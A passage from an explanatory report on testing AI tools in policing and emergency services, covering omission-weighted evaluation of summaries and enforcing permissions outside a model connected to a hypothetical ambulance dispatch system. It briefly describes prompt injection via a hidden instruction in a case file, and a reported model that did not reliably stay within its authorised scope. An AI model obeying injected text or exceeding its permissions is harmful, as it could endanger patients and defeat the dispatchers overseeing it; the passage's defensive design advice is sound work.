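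Common automatic scores are poor at finding such errors. If software transcribes "he did not have a knife" as "he did have a knife", the word error rate for a 1,000-word transcript rises by only 0.1 percentage points. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a British workshop that recommended comparing language models with experienced staff. The workshop also recommended weighting errors by the harm they could cause, which would make a missing "not" count for far more than a missing "um".

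A better test of summaries has four steps:

1. Before seeing any summary, two reviewers go through each recording and list the critical facts, including those that help the suspect.
2. The tool and an officer each summarise the same recordings.
3. Reviewers who don't know which is which check every claim in each summary against the recording.
4. They then check whether each fact on the list appears in the summary, and whether its meaning has changed.

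Suppose the test covers 100 interviews containing 500 critical facts.

| | AI summaries | Officers' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Claims with no support in the recording | 40 (2%) | 30 (2%) |
| Critical facts missing | 60 (12%) | 30 (6%) |

The AI omitted twice as many critical facts as the officers did, but a reviewer who checked only for invented facts would conclude that it was as good as they were. Checking for inventions resembles measuring positive predictive value, and checking for omissions resembles measuring sensitivity. A tool can do well on one check by sacrificing the other. For example, the statement "Police attended an incident" contains no invented facts but omits almost everything.

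Changes of meaning also need attention. In the AI version of one pair of disguised Hertfordshire extracts, a man tried to strangle the witness. In the officer's version, he put his hands around her neck but didn't squeeze. Both mention that she could breathe, but a prosecutor might treat them very differently. Only the recording can show which is closer to what she said.

The College of Policing suggests giving the same transcript to a tool and an officer, then asking an expert which result is better without revealing who wrote it. This is a useful start, but an expert who doesn't have the recording may prefer the better writing. In Hertfordshire, AI statements had fewer than half as many grammatical errors as officers' statements, but that doesn't show whether they were true.

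*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) checked claims against the source in a harder task, describing body-camera footage using both picture and sound. It tested four systems on 27 published British police recordings totalling 118 minutes. The system that did best on most measures still reported events without support in the footage 13.6% of the time. It also attributed 27.7% of remarks to the wrong speaker, an error that could make an officer's accusation look like a suspect's confession.

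These figures don't show how the systems would perform in ordinary police work. The recordings over-represent serious, high-profile incidents, and some of the models may have been trained on the footage because it was public. AI models also drafted the list of events, which people then corrected, so the list may have left out events those models missed. Agencies should test with unpublished recordings and have people list the events first.

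Participants in the workshop preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative. Bullet points make it quick to check for invented details but do little to reveal omissions. An agency could measure how much the omissions matter by giving some supervisors the full file of a closed case and others only the summary, then comparing their decisions.

### When a model can act through other software

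When a language model only writes text, a person must act on that text for it to have any effect. Some tools connect the model to other software so that it can search a database, send a message or update a record. The model produces a command, the other software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Developers often call such a tool an agent.

Errors can build up in a multi-step task before anyone notices. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a task with 20 steps has an 18% chance of at least one error. A wrong address in the first step could send every later message to the wrong household.

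An instruction in the prompt, such as "never cancel an ambulance", is only part of the text that influences what the model does. The model may misapply it, or other text may override it. A document in a case file could contain a hidden instruction to ignore the rules, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI shelved a model's planned release in September 2026 after finding that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

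The software that carries out the commands must therefore enforce the limits, whatever the model produces. If Northmoor, the hypothetical ambulance service, connected a language model to its dispatch system, it could set these permissions:

| Action | Limit enforced outside the model |
|---|---|
| Read patient records | The tool's account can open only records of patients now waiting |
| Suggest the next patient | The dispatch system rejects anyone who isn't eligible |
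| Send an ambulance | Only a dispatcher's personal login can do this |
| Cancel or downgrade an ambulance | The tool's account has no such command |
| Text a waiting patient | Fixed messages only, to the number on the call record |

Northmoor should also consider how permissions combine. Reading medical notes and sending texts may each seem harmless, but a tool that could do both freely might send one patient's diagnosis to another. Limiting the tool to fixed messages prevents this. The tool shouldn't be able to change its own permissions or delete its logs.

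Requiring a dispatcher to approve each action helps only if the dispatcher can see what the action will do. A prompt such as "Close duplicate call?" isn't enough if the model has wrongly matched calls about two different emergencies. The screen should show both original records so that the dispatcher doesn't have to rely on the model's description of them.

An ordinary silent trial can't fully test such a tool, because each action changes what happens next. Northmoor would first need a copy of its dispatch system with invented patients, where the tool could act without affecting anyone. Testers should also send forbidden commands directly from the tool's account. If they relied on the model to send them and it sent none during the test, they might wrongly conclude that the system blocks them.
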